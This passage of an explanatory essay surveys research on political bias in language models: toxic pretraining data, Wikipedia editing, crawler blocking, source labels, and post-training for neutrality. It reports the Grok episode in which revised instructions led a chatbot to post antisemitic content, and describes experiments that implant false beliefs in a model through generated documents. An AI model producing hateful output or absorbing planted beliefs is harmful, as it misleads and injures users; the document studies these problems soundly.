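Including every political side also means including each side's abusive writers, whose text a careful developer would prefer to keep out. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, tested training on toxic language and found that whether it makes a model worse depends on what happens after pretraining.

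The researchers trained a series of models with about a billion parameters each on text from C4, a filtered web corpus, and added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum notorious for abuse. The 4chan share ranged from 0 to 25 percent. The amount of C4 text stayed the same, so adding 4chan posts did not displace any clean text. The researchers then tried several ways of making the models less toxic and used an automatic tool to score the models' output from 0 for harmless to 100 for highly toxic.

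One treatment was a prompt asking for respectful language. Two others were standard kinds of post-training, one on example answers and the other on preferences between answers. The last was steering, which leaves the trained model unchanged but shifts its internal activity away from a direction associated with toxicity as it generates text. The table gives the scores on prompts that include hostile statements about minorities.

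| Treatment after pretraining | No 4chan text | 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.40 | 49.50 |
| Prompt asking for respect | 32.12 | 29.07 |
| Training on example answers | 39.27 | 37.62 |
| Training on preferences | 38.86 | 27.45 |
| Weak steering | 36.30 | 16.25 |

Adding 4chan text to the training data made the untreated model more toxic. After every treatment, however, the model trained with 4chan text was less toxic than the one trained only on clean text. The difference was slight after training on example answers and large after steering. With steering, toxicity was lowest when 4chan text made up about 10 percent of the training data, and it rose again above that share. Stronger steering lowered the toxicity score to 2.63 but made the model markedly worse at predicting ordinary text.

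Li and colleagues explain the result by how models store concepts. A model represents more concepts than it has internal dimensions, so concepts overlap, and they expect a rare concept to overlap heavily with unrelated ones. Suppressing the rare concept then disturbs the others too. In a toy model with four dimensions and twelve patterns, a rare pattern overlapped less with the others as the researchers added examples of it. In the larger models, simple classifiers reading the models' internal activity recognised toxic text slightly but reliably better when the training data included 4chan posts. The finding also fits the result of Maini and colleagues, whose model complied with more harmful requests when it was trained on only the safest documents.

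It is still unknown whether partisan text works the same way, because Li and colleagues measured only toxicity and left other traits to future research. Their 4chan posts came from a board called Politically Incorrect, but they did not measure the models' political lean. If the analogy holds, a model trained on openly partisan articles might represent partisanship more distinctly, and post-training could then reduce it with less damage to the model's other abilities.

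The analogy with toxicity is weak in two places. First, the target for toxicity is zero, and nearly everyone agrees on that direction. Political lean runs in two directions, so someone has to decide where the middle is before a developer can steer a model towards it. Second, C4 contained hardly any toxic text, whereas web corpora already contain a great deal of partisan text, so adding more of what is common would probably have little effect. If the explanation holds for politics, it supports adding text from the side that is rare, and only for developers who will do the later correction. Anyone who uses the model without that correction gets only the harm, which in this experiment was eight points more toxicity.

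### What Wikipedia's editors show

Wikipedia provides evidence on a much larger scale. Anyone can edit it, and people with opposing politics often work on the same article. In *Do Experts or Crowd-Based Models Produce More Bias?*, Greenstein and Zhu (2018) matched 3,918 Wikipedia articles on American politics with articles on the same topics in *Encyclopædia Britannica*, which relies on experts. They measured slant by counting phrases typical of each party, such as "death tax" and "estate tax" for the same tax, and defined bias as the size of the slant, regardless of direction.

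Wikipedia's articles leaned more towards the Democrats than Britannica's and were more biased. Much of the difference came from length, as Wikipedia's articles were more than twice as long on average, and per word the two hardly differed. Doubling the number of revisions or contributors was associated with a 0.01 fall in bias, while doubling the length was associated with a 0.02 rise. The most heavily revised articles were about as unbiased as Britannica's. But the average Wikipedia article, after 1,924 revisions by 839 people, was still more biased than Britannica's, and Greenstein and Zhu conclude that revision reduces bias only mildly. In an earlier paper, they found that most Wikipedia articles receive little attention and keep something close to their original slant.

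These studies count editors and revisions but don't measure disagreement. In *The Wisdom of Polarized Crowds*, Shi and colleagues (2017) estimated editors' politics from whether they mostly worked on liberal or conservative topics. Teams with a balance of liberal and conservative editors produced better articles than teams of like-minded editors. The effect was strongest for political articles but also appeared in articles on social issues and science. On the pages where editors discuss their changes, the mixed teams argued longer and more constructively, and appealed more often to Wikipedia's rules. *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* (2023), which compares the Serbo-Croatian Wikipedias, likewise treats polarisation among Serbian editors as a strength. A better article isn't necessarily more neutral, but one that editors with opposing views have argued over is more likely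 to present several points of view.

Greenstein, Gu and Zhu (2021), in *Ideology and Composition Among an Online Crowd*, examined whether the moderation occurred because strongly slanted editors softened their own contributions or because they contributed less and left more of the work to others. Changes in who took part accounted for 80 to 90 percent of it. In terms of the mixture formula, the content became more moderate mostly because the shares *w_g* changed, and much less because any group changed its answers *p_g*(*a*). Editors also tended to work on articles that slanted against their own views, so people who could supply the missing side joined without being recruited. This doesn't happen with a training corpus, so its developer has to look for the missing perspectives.

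Wikipedia's editors also have to agree on one text, which the contributors to a corpus don't. Greenstein and Zhu describe a dispute over gun control in which neither camp persuaded the other, but the two agreed on how to word each side's position. In a corpus, the two camps' articles remain separate, and a model trained on them may learn to produce one or the other without learning to write the compromise. Developers could narrow this gap by including the arguments themselves, such as Wikipedia's discussion pages and parliamentary debates, in which each side has to respond to what the other said. No experiment described here has tested whether that makes a model more even-handed.

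### Which sources developers can get

All of this assumes that the sources are available, but many publishers now refuse to supply them. A website can post a file called robots.txt, which specifies which pages may be visited by crawlers, the programs that collect web pages. Compliance is voluntary, but *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) reports research from 2025 which found that the crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta complied. So did the crawler of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that supplies much of the text in many corpora.

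Bouchaud and Ramaciotti collected these files from 3,668 news outlets and compared them with ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, which assesses outlets' politics and accuracy. OpenAI's training crawler was blocked by 58.0 percent of the neutral outlets, 19.6 percent of the left-leaning ones and 4.1 percent of the right-leaning ones. The gap by accuracy was similar, with 55.4 percent of outlets rated high for factual reporting blocking the crawler, compared with 3.7 percent of those rated low.

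Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025), in *Is Misinformation More Open?*, found the same pattern with a longer list of crawlers. Of the reputable news sites that had a robots.txt file, 60.0 percent blocked at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1 percent of misinformation sites. Only 23 percent of the reputable sites did so in September 2023. Both studies rely on the same organisation's ratings, which are human judgments and mostly cover English-language media. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues also could not see which sites ended up in any company's training data.

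Among the largest publishers, blocking follows political lines less closely. Tobitt (2026), in *Eight in ten of world's biggest news websites now block AI training bots*, reports that the BBC, the New York Times and two conservative papers, the Daily Mail and the Telegraph, block every AI crawler in the analysis. Fox News, GB News and the Independent allow them all. Blocking also varies by country. At the end of 2023, 79 percent of the most widely used news sites in the United States blocked OpenAI's crawlers, compared with 20 percent in both Mexico and Poland, according to Fletcher (2024), in *How many news websites block AI crawlers*.

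These figures change the practical objection to inclusion. Right-leaning outlets are the easiest to crawl, so blocking can't explain why right-leaning text is scarcer than left-leaning text. Developers are losing the politically neutral and factually careful sources. A corpus could therefore contain equal numbers of partisans from both parties, and look balanced by the mixture formula, while containing less and less of the reporting that would show which of them had the facts right.

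FineWeb, a cleaned English-language corpus made from Common Crawl, shows signs of this. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that the share of its text from outlets with a high factual rating fell from 0.46 to 0.26 percent between the releases for 2020 and 2025. The share from hyperpartisan sources grew by 29 percent on the right and 19 percent on the left. Blocking is a plausible cause, but comparing two releases can't rule out others, such as partisan sites publishing more.

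Paying publishers would bring back some of the missing sources. The Telegraph's head of search told the analysts that publishers block crawlers because there is "almost no value exchange", a commercial complaint rather than a political one. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that The Times, Bild and Le Monde admitted OpenAI's crawlers while blocking others, and they attribute such exceptions to licensing agreements. Other text is still available because it was collected before sites blocked crawlers. More than 20 percent of the text that FineWeb's educational subset had collected before 2024 came from sites that have since blocked Common Crawl. Developers can also recover political text by filtering less, since the word list used to filter C4 removed legislative debates that nobody had tried to withhold.

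A developer who can't afford licences might instead give more weight to the reliable outlets that remain. If outlets with high and low factual ratings publish equal amounts of text, and crawlers obey every block, the reliable outlets' share of what a crawler can collect falls from 50 to 32 percent. Reweighting it back to 50 percent would reduce the effective sample size only slightly, from 1,000 documents to about 865 by Kish's formula.

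But giving extra weight to outlets that admit crawlers makes them stand in for the ones that don't, and the two groups may differ. The *Literary Digest* had the same problem when only 24 percent of the people it polled replied. Later research attributed most of the poll's error to who replied, since people who strongly disliked Roosevelt were more willing to mail back their answers. Counting a small local paper that never wrote a robots.txt rule more heavily won't supply what the BBC or the New York Times would have reported.

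## The case for keeping every source and labelling it

Filtering removes partisan text from a corpus and inclusion adds more, but neither tags a party pamphlet as a different kind of text from an encyclopedia article. Source labelling keeps both documents and marks each with its origin or reliability. The aim is for the model to learn what each side says without adopting it, as the clergy Mill described could study heretical arguments without accepting them.

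Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) point out in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* that people judge a text partly by its source, whereas ordinary pretraining treats all documents alike. It treats a meme joking that "Tim doesn't cook anymore" the same way as a biography of Apple's Tim Cook. Political text has the same problem, since a corpus may contain a senator's press release, a parody of it and a fact-check of it, with only their wording to tell them apart.

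### How a label works

Suppose a developer puts the line "source: conservative magazine" before every article from such magazines, and a matching line before every other text. The model then uses the label, along with the rest of the preceding text, to predict each word. Using the label lowers the loss whenever it helps predict what follows, so the model learns to write differently after different labels. When a user later asks a question, the developer can put the label for the desired kind of source before the question, or use no label.

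In the mixture formula, a label has the same effect as an opening that reveals the author's politics. In the minimum-wage example, an accurate left-leaning label raises the probability of favouring a rise from 0.725 to 0.9, and a right-leaning one lowers it to 0.2. These two labelled probabilities don't depend on each side's share of the corpus. Labelling mistakes reduce the difference between them. If one in ten documents labelled right-leaning is really left-leaning, the probability after that label rises from 0.2 to 0.27 (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.9).

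Without a label, the idealised model goes back to 0.725. Labelling therefore lets a developer choose among the views in a corpus but doesn't make the default answer more neutral. To get a more neutral answer, the developer has to supply the label of a neutral kind of source, or use the left-leaning and right-leaning labels in turn and present both results.

### Labels against filters

*Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) compared labelling with filtering. The researchers wanted models to avoid toxic language, personal information such as email addresses, and Python code that breaks the language's style guide. An automatic scorer rated each sentence or line of code in the training text, and the researchers put a "good" or "bad" tag before it based on its score. The labelled models trained on all the text, then generated new text following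 a "good" tag. The filtered models trained only on the better-scoring documents, repeated several times to keep the amount of training the same.

Text from an ordinary model had an average toxicity score of 0.0141, compared with 0.0011 for the labelled model. Filtering was also effective, and it beat labelling on code style. But on personal information and code style, filtering damaged the models' general ability more than any other method tested. The researchers measured that ability by how closely a model's predictions matched those of a much larger one.

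Labels also worked better when they were used from the start of pretraining. On personal information, where a lower score is better, the model trained with labels throughout scored 0.0013, while the best method applied only to the second half of training scored 0.0018. Neither approach made the models safe against a determined user. When another model searched for prompts that provoke bad output, it was still finding more effective ones after ten rounds.

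These models were very small, with 124 million parameters, and the scorers that assigned the tags also graded the results. The experiment therefore shows how well a model can learn to match the scorers' toxicity ratings, which may differ from a reader's.

Still, it supports the main argument for labels over filters. The right threshold for a filter depends on *L*, the harm of dropping a good document. A label makes *L* smaller because the model still learns from a document that the scorer has misjudged. *L* doesn't fall to zero, since a fair article tagged "bad" will have less influence on what the model writes after a "good" tag.

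### Labels that only give the origin

A web address comes with the document, so using it as a label avoids the judgement about each sentence that a "good" tag requires. Gao and colleagues put the site's address, such as en.wikipedia.org, before each document for the first 90 percent of pretraining and left it out for the last 10 percent. A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way on 160 billion tokens did as well on average, over ten standard tests, as an ordinary model trained on 240 billion tokens.

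The last phase without addresses was essential. A model trained with an address before every document averaged 50.3 percent on tests without addresses, compared with 55.7 percent for ordinary training and 56.7 percent for the two-phase method.

The researchers could also use the addresses to steer the finished model. On a test of common sense, it scored 54.7 percent with no address before the question, 60.9 percent with a trivia website's address and 53.6 percent with 4chan's. Wikipedia's address cut toxic output several-fold compared with an ordinary model given no address. A news agency's address might likewise draw out plainer political prose than a campaign site's, but Gao and colleagues didn't test this. They also didn't examine how labels interact with post-training, which every chatbot goes through.

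Replacing each address with a random string worked just as well for training. The benefit apparently came only from showing which documents belonged together, so a label can be useful without judging its source. But it does have to be specific, since keeping only the ending of the address, such as "org", lost half of the gain. *Beyond URLs* (2025) likewise found that detailed labels speed up training, while coarse ones make no noticeable difference. Marking documents only as left or right might therefore do little for a model's general learning, although Korbak and colleagues steered their models well with just two tags.

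Labels can also help a model remember scarce but useful text. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models on biographies of invented people. One-eighth of the text covered people whose details appeared a hundred times each during training. The rest was junk, biographies drawn from a pool of 100 million other people who rarely reappeared. With the junk present, the models stored up to twenty times less about the useful group, even though its details appeared just as often. Putting a special token before the useful biographies, with no explanation of what it meant, narrowed the gap to a factor of two. But the junk never contradicted the useful text, as partisan sources often do, so the result doesn't show whether labels help a model handle disagreement.

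A model learns to say where it learned a fact better when a document's label is repeated throughout the text than when it appears only at the start. Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024), in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, gave 100,000 documents about invented people their own identifiers and trained a model with 1.1 billion parameters on them. They then used half of the documents to teach the model to answer questions and cite a document, and tested it on the other half. When the identifier appeared only at the beginning of each document, the model cited badly and answered fewer questions correctly. When the identifier followed every sentence, the model answered 88.8 percent of the questions correctly, and its first choice of document was right for 47.3 percent of those correct answers.

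A chatbot that could reliably cite its sources for news would let readers see whether a claim came from a ministry or from its critics, and judge it for themselves. Training it would take much more compute, because repeating the document identifiers made the training text about 80 percent longer. A version that needed less compute put the identifier once at the end and had the model recite the rest of the document before citing it, which also worked reasonably well.

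### Documents marked as false

Labelling protects truthfulness only if a model can train on a falsehood marked as false without coming to believe it. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Believe It or Not*. They count a model as believing a claim if it uses the claim in its work, draws conclusions from it and defends it when challenged.

The researchers started with a finished chatbot, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. For each false claim, they generated 40,000 documents, including news articles and textbooks, that treated it as true, and trained the chatbot on these together with 40,000 ordinary web pages. The claims ranged from plausible ones, such as that the golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to the LIV tour in 2022, to absurd ones, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law. When the documents carried no warning, the chatbot usually treated the plausible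 claims as true after training, and it kept affirming them through four rounds of debate with another model.

The researchers then put a warning at the top of every document saying its purpose was to make models believe something false. A longer version pointed out which parts were untrue. Both warnings weakened belief in the absurd claims but had little or no effect on the plausible ones. The chatbot could understand the warnings, since it easily identified the documents as false when asked, but it didn't apply that understanding during training on them.

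Another method did work. The researchers replaced the documents with conversations, each opening with an instruction that listed the claims as false and told the chatbot to answer as if they were true. Without the instruction, the chatbot no longer treated any of the claims as true. Slocum and colleagues suggest that this training changes how a model role-plays but not its ordinary answers. The same instruction was less effective at the top of a document.

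Most political falsehoods are more like the claim about the golfer than the one about gravity, because they contradict no law of nature. If the claim that Ukraine shelled its own monastery were marked "false" in the corpus, a model might still learn it as fact. But the experiment was a severe test, because it repeated one claim at a time without accurate articles to contradict it, and the chatbot had no earlier training on what such warnings meant.

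The form of the label may matter. In informal experiments posted on the forum LessWrong, the user gabeorosan also found that a plain statement that a document was false had little effect on models' belief in it. Belief fell significantly more when the label attributed the document to a known fiction author or reported a credible expert's denial. The user thinks this is because models have often seen such framings in ordinary text. If that is right, "published by a Russian state agency and denied by investigators at the site" would be a better label than "false".

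Models can also learn to rely on labels through practice. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, a 2026 paper, trained a model on documents about many invented facts, with each document's fact in a tag at the top. The model then tended to accept whatever fact the tag contained when it answered a question, and this tendency grew with the number of facts in training. A corpus with labels on millions of documents would give a model far more practice than the single warning that Slocum and colleagues used. But a model trained to trust its labels might also trust false ones.

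### Questions that arrive without a label

Users don't put source labels on their questions, and a model that depends on labels may do worse without them. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues, 2025) studied this with artificial languages. The grammar of each sentence depended on five choices, each between two sets of rules, and the label revealed some or all of those choices. Half of the training sentences had no label. The researchers then gave the models the beginnings of unlabelled sentences and counted how often the models completed them grammatically.

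| Symbols in the prompt | No labels in training | Labels with three choices | Labels with all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 81.0% | 7.2% | 0.0% |
| 10 | 83.4% | 88.4% | 74.0% |
| 25 | 81.6% | 87.8% | 83.0% |

The models trained with detailed labels almost always failed when the prompt had five symbols, because they hadn't learned to work out the grammar from so little text. With longer prompts, they caught up with the model trained without labels, and some did better.

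Gao and colleagues avoided such a collapse by leaving out the labels at the end of training. But most of their tests put five worked examples before each question, and these long prompts may have hidden some of the loss in performance. That loss could matter for political questions, which are often a single line with no hint of a political side.

### How close the tests come to politics

The experiments so far concern toxicity, personal information, code, general knowledge and invented facts. *MAPLE* (Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos, 2026) comes closer to politics by pretraining models on news articles labelled with their web address, country and continent. It then tests whether a model changes its answer when the country changes, using questions whose answers depend on the country, such as which agency publishes the census.

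All the models in the main comparison received the country's name with the question, but only some had been trained with labels. Training with labels brought modest gains. Among models with 3 billion parameters, it raised the share of question pairs on which the model shifted towards the right answer for both countries from 21.4 to 24.1 percent. Among models with 1 billion parameters, the share rose from 6.0 to 7.8 percent.

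The questions covered government and civic institutions, but each had one correct answer per country. Left-leaning and right-leaning outlets disagree about the same country, often over values, where no answer is correct. None of the experiments described here labelled text by party or measured whether labels changed a model's political lean.

### The judgement inside a label

Labelling sources by reliability moves the political judgement from the filter to the label. *TRACE* (2025), a system for rating web pages, trains a model to score reliability from 0.1 to 1. Its instructions list both factual accuracy and the "number of alternative viewpoints" among the criteria, which mixes truthfulness with neutrality. A page stating that some American states have no death penalty needs no alternative viewpoint, yet it could score lower than a page that presents the matter as a dispute.

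Quality labels have a similar problem. One of those compared in *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) comes from a classifier trained on 450,000 web pages that the language model Llama 3 had rated for educational value. If Llama 3 rates one side's writing as more educational, the label will pass that bias on to every model trained with it.

Defenders of labelling can reply that a developer should record only a source's origin, which is a matter of fact, and not judge its reliability. Gao and colleagues' experiment with random strings shows that training doesn't require such a judgment. Someone still has to choose which label to use when the model answers, but that choice is visible, and a developer can change it in a day or let users make it. Restoring documents that a filter has deleted, by contrast, means training the model again.

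A model may learn from labelled training data which sources are more reliable. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2023) describes a model trained on statements that matched made-up names with famous people. Statements under one random tag agreed with questions and answers elsewhere in the training data, and statements under another contradicted them. When the training data included new statements under both tags, with no related questions and answers, the model absorbed more from those under the tag that had been accurate before. The effect was small but grew with model size.

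Slocum and colleagues found no such effect when they changed only the people and institutions cited in their documents, so an impressive name may matter less than a consistent record. But in the experiment with tags, a good record meant agreement with the rest of the training data. If most of a corpus repeats the same political error, the outlets that repeat it will have the best record, and a model could learn to treat the few that got it right as unreliable.

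## The case for correcting the model after training

Even a model trained on a labelled corpus needs a default way of answering unlabelled questions, and developers set that default in post-training. Those who would leave the corpus alone argue that post-training is also the best stage to correct a political lean. A model trained on the full corpus can already write in many political voices, so the developer only has to teach it which one to use. That takes hundreds of examples instead of terabytes of text, and a developer who gets it wrong can try again without repeating the pretraining. Post-training is also the only kind of training available to a company that builds on someone else's model.

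### How developers change a finished model

The simplest kind of post-training is fine-tuning on example answers. The model learns to predict these answers word by word, as it did with the corpus. If the examples treat both sides fairly, the model learns to do the same.

In preference training, developers often use the judgements of people or other models to train a reward model, a second model that scores answers. During reinforcement learning, the chatbot writes several answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. For political questions, the score can measure neutrality, and a general-purpose chatbot with written grading instructions can replace the reward model.

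Developers usually add a penalty that keeps the chatbot close to its starting point. If *r*(*a*) is the reward for answer *a* and *β* is the strength of the penalty, the best possible result gives each answer a probability proportional to its old probability times a factor that grows with the reward:

*P*_new(*a*) ∝ *P*_old(*a*) · e^(*r*(*a*)/*β*).

Suppose a model gives a balanced answer 40 percent of the time and a one-sided answer otherwise, and the balanced answer earns 5*β* more reward. The odds of a balanced answer grow by a factor of e⁵, or about 148, so its probability rises to 99 percent.

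The easiest method is to use a system prompt, a set of instructions that the developer puts before every conversation. The developer can instruct the model to present both sides or avoid loaded terms, and can rewrite the prompt in minutes without changing the model itself.

### Three hundred written examples

In *Improving Neutral Point of View Text Generation through Parameter-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, Hoffmann, Ahlheim and colleagues (2025) compared all these methods on one model, Google's PaLM 2. Four writers from three countries, with different religious backgrounds, wrote 300 answers to questions on 89 controversial topics, such as the death penalty and the drinking age. They followed an adapted version of Wikipedia's neutrality policy and criticised one another's drafts. Some asked relatives or friends with radically different views to explain those views. The writers also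 produced deliberately slanted answers, because a reward model needs bad examples as well as good ones.

At least three annotators rated each answer from 0 to 5. The researchers fine-tuned the model on the 132 answers that scored 4 or more, trained a reward model on all 300 ratings, and used the reward model for reinforcement learning. They adjusted the whole model in some versions and trained only a small add-on with a few million parameters in others. They also tried picking the highest-scoring of ten answers from the unchanged model.

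The test used ten question templates on the 89 topics and on 30 new ones. Some templates were loaded, such as one that says everyone should support a cause and ends with "right?". Another model, Gemini 1.5, judged whether each answer was neutral. Its judgments had matched the human verdict on 95 percent of the written answers. Similar automatic graders checked for supporting details and oversimplification. The table gives the results for the 89 familiar topics. In every row except the first, the prompt also included an instruction to answer neutrally.

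| Method | Neutral | Has supporting details | Oversimplified |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 56.4% | 36.6% |
| Instruction only | 80.6% | 36.9% | 58.2% |
| Best of ten answers | 87.1% | 69.8% | 15.8% |
| Fine-tuning, whole model | 94.9% | 80.0% | 42.3% |
| Fine-tuning, add-on | 96.9% | 58.3% | 31.2% |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement, whole model | 96.8% | 84.1% | 37.8% |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement, add-on | 99.0% | 84.9% | 8.3% |

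The instruction alone doubled the share of neutral answers but made them less detailed and cruder. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on the add-on made answers more neutral and more detailed. This training worked just as well on the 30 new topics, where 99.3 percent of answers were neutral. Training the whole model worked less well on new topics. After fine-tuning alone, the share of these models' answers with supporting details fell from 80 percent on familiar topics to 54 percent on new ones, which suggests that the models had partly memorised the examples. Without fine-tuning first, reinforcement learning on the add-on reached only 83.6 percent, less than picking the best of ten answers.

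A neutral answer in this experiment can still be false. To show what reinforcement learning adds, the paper compares two answers about gerrymandering, the drawing of electoral districts to favour one party. The better-rated answer has more specifics, including the claim that the Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that partisan gerrymandering is "not unconstitutional". The court ruled that federal courts can't decide the question. The grader for supporting details scores answers on their specifics without checking them, so training on its scores may reward confident errors. Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledge that their models still invent facts and say that so few examples are unlikely to fix this.

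Their definition of neutrality also departs from Wikipedia's by treating peer-reviewed studies and widespread moral positions equally. That is defensible for questions like whether to keep the death penalty, but if the model carried this approach over to whether vaccines cause autism, it would create false balance. The researchers left out topics with a scientific consensus, so their test can't show whether this happens.

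### Training for even framing

Phan and colleagues, whose paired test found uneven framing in leading models, also developed a training method to remove it. They had a language model select about 500 issues with clear left and right sides from Wikipedia's list of controversial issues. From these they made 500 open requests, such as "Tell me about" followed by a topic, and 500 requests to explain how good or bad one side's position is.

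For each open request, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote two reference answers, one as a covert left-wing activist and one as a covert right-wing activist, with orders to avoid false claims. The model in training, Alibaba's Qwen3-14B, then wrote its own answers, and Gemini placed each on a scale from 1, as slanted as the left-wing reference, to 5, as slanted as the right-wing one. Gemini also scored how much substance the answer had. The reward is the product of two numbers:

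- for slant, 4 at the midpoint, 2 one step away from it and 1 at either end;
- for substance, 3 for a real conclusion, 1 for fence-sitting and 0 for an empty or broken answer.

A balanced answer therefore scores 12 if it reaches a conclusion and 4 if it doesn't. A mildly slanted answer with a conclusion scores 6, so the training rewards it more than a balanced answer without one. For Hoffmann and colleagues, however, the best answers describe the positions and let the reader decide. Two methods meant to make a model neutral can thus push it in different directions.

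Requests to praise or criticise one side had a separate reward, based only on helpfulness. Using either reward alone would encourage one of the shortcuts that the paired test's two scores are meant to detect.

After training, the model's score for even framing rose from 20.9 to 61.5 percent, and its score for real help rose from 51.6 to 95.1 percent. The best of the other models, Grok 4.1 Fast, scored 47.4 and 87.6 percent. GPT-5.5 graded this comparison and wasn't the judge used in training, so the result doesn't depend on that judge's preferences. Three other judges also ranked the trained model first on average, although one of them gave it only 45.2 percent for framing. On Anthropic's paired test, which uses different prompts, the model improved from 82 to 98 percent and stopped refusing requests.

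The training also changed behaviour that it didn't target. Phan and colleagues asked the model to choose between outcomes that affected different groups of people, and used its choices to calculate how much it valued their lives. The typical gap in value between white people and other racial groups shrank from a factor of about 38 to about 3, and the gap between political moderates and other political groups shrank from about 28 to about 5. The model's policy choices moved towards the centre but stayed on the Democratic side, going from −8.1 to −5.0 on a scale that puts a simulated Joe Biden at −9.4 and a simulated Mitt Romney at +9.5.

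The helpfulness scores all come from political requests, so they don't show whether the model still writes code or solves equations as well as before. Hoffmann and colleagues also scored only answers on controversial topics.

The most doubtful step is defining the middle as the midpoint between two reference texts that an AI wrote, because another AI would have put it elsewhere. When GPT-5.5 tried to write the references, 55 percent of its pairs were so similar that they could hardly mark the ends of a scale. If the right-wing references are milder than the left-wing ones, the midpoint moves left and the trained model moves with it. Phan and colleagues concede that the midpoint on an issue need not be the consensus position. It need not be true either, although the judge's checklist includes false balance as a fault.

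### Instructions alone

A company can skip this training if a few sentences in the system prompt are enough. Andrew Hall and two co-authors found that a small change to the prompt led many models to take a more neutral stance that more users trusted, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business. But an answer can look more neutral because it contains less. When Phan and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.7 the instructions on even-handedness that Anthropic uses on its website, the score for even framing rose from 39.3 to 50.8 percent, but the score for real help fell from 64.3 to 52.4 percent, so the average of the two barely changed. Hoffmann and colleagues found a similar tradeoff with PaLM 2, a much older model from another company.

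Instructions can also make a model far worse. Czopek's *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (2025) reports that xAI updated Grok's published instructions over the weekend of 4 July 2025 to tell it not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims. Grok then posted antisemitic comments on X and, according to Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler*, named Hitler as the best person to deal with "anti-white hate".

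xAI blamed an update made late on 7 July, which had brought back outdated instructions and stayed live for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. These instructions led Grok to mirror the tone and context of posts on X, even extremist ones, as The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes deeply for Grok's horrific behavior* explains. They also told it not to follow mainstream opinion or the media blindly. xAI removed them and wrote new ones, which told Grok to trust its own "knowledge and values" and to assume that both the media and X are biased.

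The company and its owner disagreed about the cause. xAI said the underlying model was not to blame, according to JNS's *xAI apologizes after Grok posts antisemitic, violent content*. But on 12 July, Musk wrote that he had spent hours on the system prompt without success, because "too much garbage" was coming in at the level of the foundation model, the pretrained model underneath the chatbot. Talia Ringer, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, had also suspected that a real fix would need retraining, and called filters and prompt changes "Band-Aids" in Value the Markets' *Musk's xAI scrubs inappropriate posts after Grok chatbot makes antisemitic comments*.

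Both accounts may be partly right. The timing suggests that the instructions were the trigger, but they could only bring out what Grok could already write. Nobody ran the same instructions on a model trained on a cleaner corpus, so we don't know how much the corpus contributed. The episode does weaken the argument that correcting a model after training is better because it takes little effort, since a correction installed in minutes can be undone just as quickly.

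### What OpenAI and Anthropic aim for

OpenAI wants ChatGPT to be objective by default, with the user in control. Its test from October 2025 uses about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic comes in five versions, from an emotionally charged liberal one to an emotionally charged conservative one. GPT-5 grades the answers for five faults:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint;
- amplifying the user's slant;
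- stating political opinions as the model's own;
- covering one side more than the other;
- refusing to answer without good reason.

OpenAI reports that, by this measure, its GPT-5 models were about 30 percent less biased than their predecessors. The models stayed close to objective on neutral questions but were less objective on charged ones, especially charged liberal ones. The company also estimates that fewer than 0.01 percent of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. Because most conversations aren't about politics, the rate among political responses could be much higher. If one response in a thousand were political, a rate of 0.01 percent would mean that one political response in ten was biased.

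The progress may not have lasted. Phan and colleagues ran their own test on successive OpenAI models and averaged the scores for framing and help. GPT-4o scored 40.4 percent and GPT-5 scored 64.7 percent, which fits the company's account. But GPT-5.2 fell to 43.0 percent, and GPT-5.5 scored only 57.2 percent. Grok dropped from 67.5 percent in version 4.1 Fast to 48.4 percent in version 4.3. Each new version gets new post-training, so its developer has to make the correction again.

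Anthropic wants Claude to cover opposing views in equal depth and not to offer its opinions unless asked. Since early 2024, it has used reinforcement learning to reward answers that fit written character traits. One trait is to answer so that "someone could neither identify me as being a conservative nor liberal". Anthropic also puts instructions in the system prompt, which it admits are not foolproof.

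Anthropic's paired test of November 2025 measures how even-handed a model is, how often it acknowledges opposing views, and how often it refuses requests. Claude Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views in 46 percent of its answers and refused 5 percent of requests. The percentages are only roughly comparable between companies, because Claude, Grok and Llama ran with their system prompts while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without any.

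Anthropic has continued to report on political bias in its system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. In 2026 it found Claude Opus 4.8 substantially more likely than Opus 4.7 to acknowledge opposing perspectives. In the June card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it reported performance on bias and integrity similar to that of earlier models. More frequent acknowledgement isn't always an improvement, since a model that adds caveats mainly to one side's arguments would also score higher.

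### Training for truth can move a model left

Both companies want their models to be accurate as well as neutral. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, found that these goals can interfere with each other. They first tested three published reward models that other developers had trained on ordinary human preferences. All three scored left-leaning statements higher than right-leaning ones, so post-training can itself add a political lean.

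The researchers then trained reward models to prefer true statements to false ones. They used four sets of facts: claims drawn from Wikipedia, school science, questions that invite common misconceptions, and obvious truths and falsehoods written by AI. They trained base models of three sizes on each set, which produced twelve reward models. They tested each one on 13,855 pairs of political statements, with one statement from the left and one from the right on the same topic. In 11 of the 12, the left-leaning statements got the higher average score, and the gap usually grew with model size.

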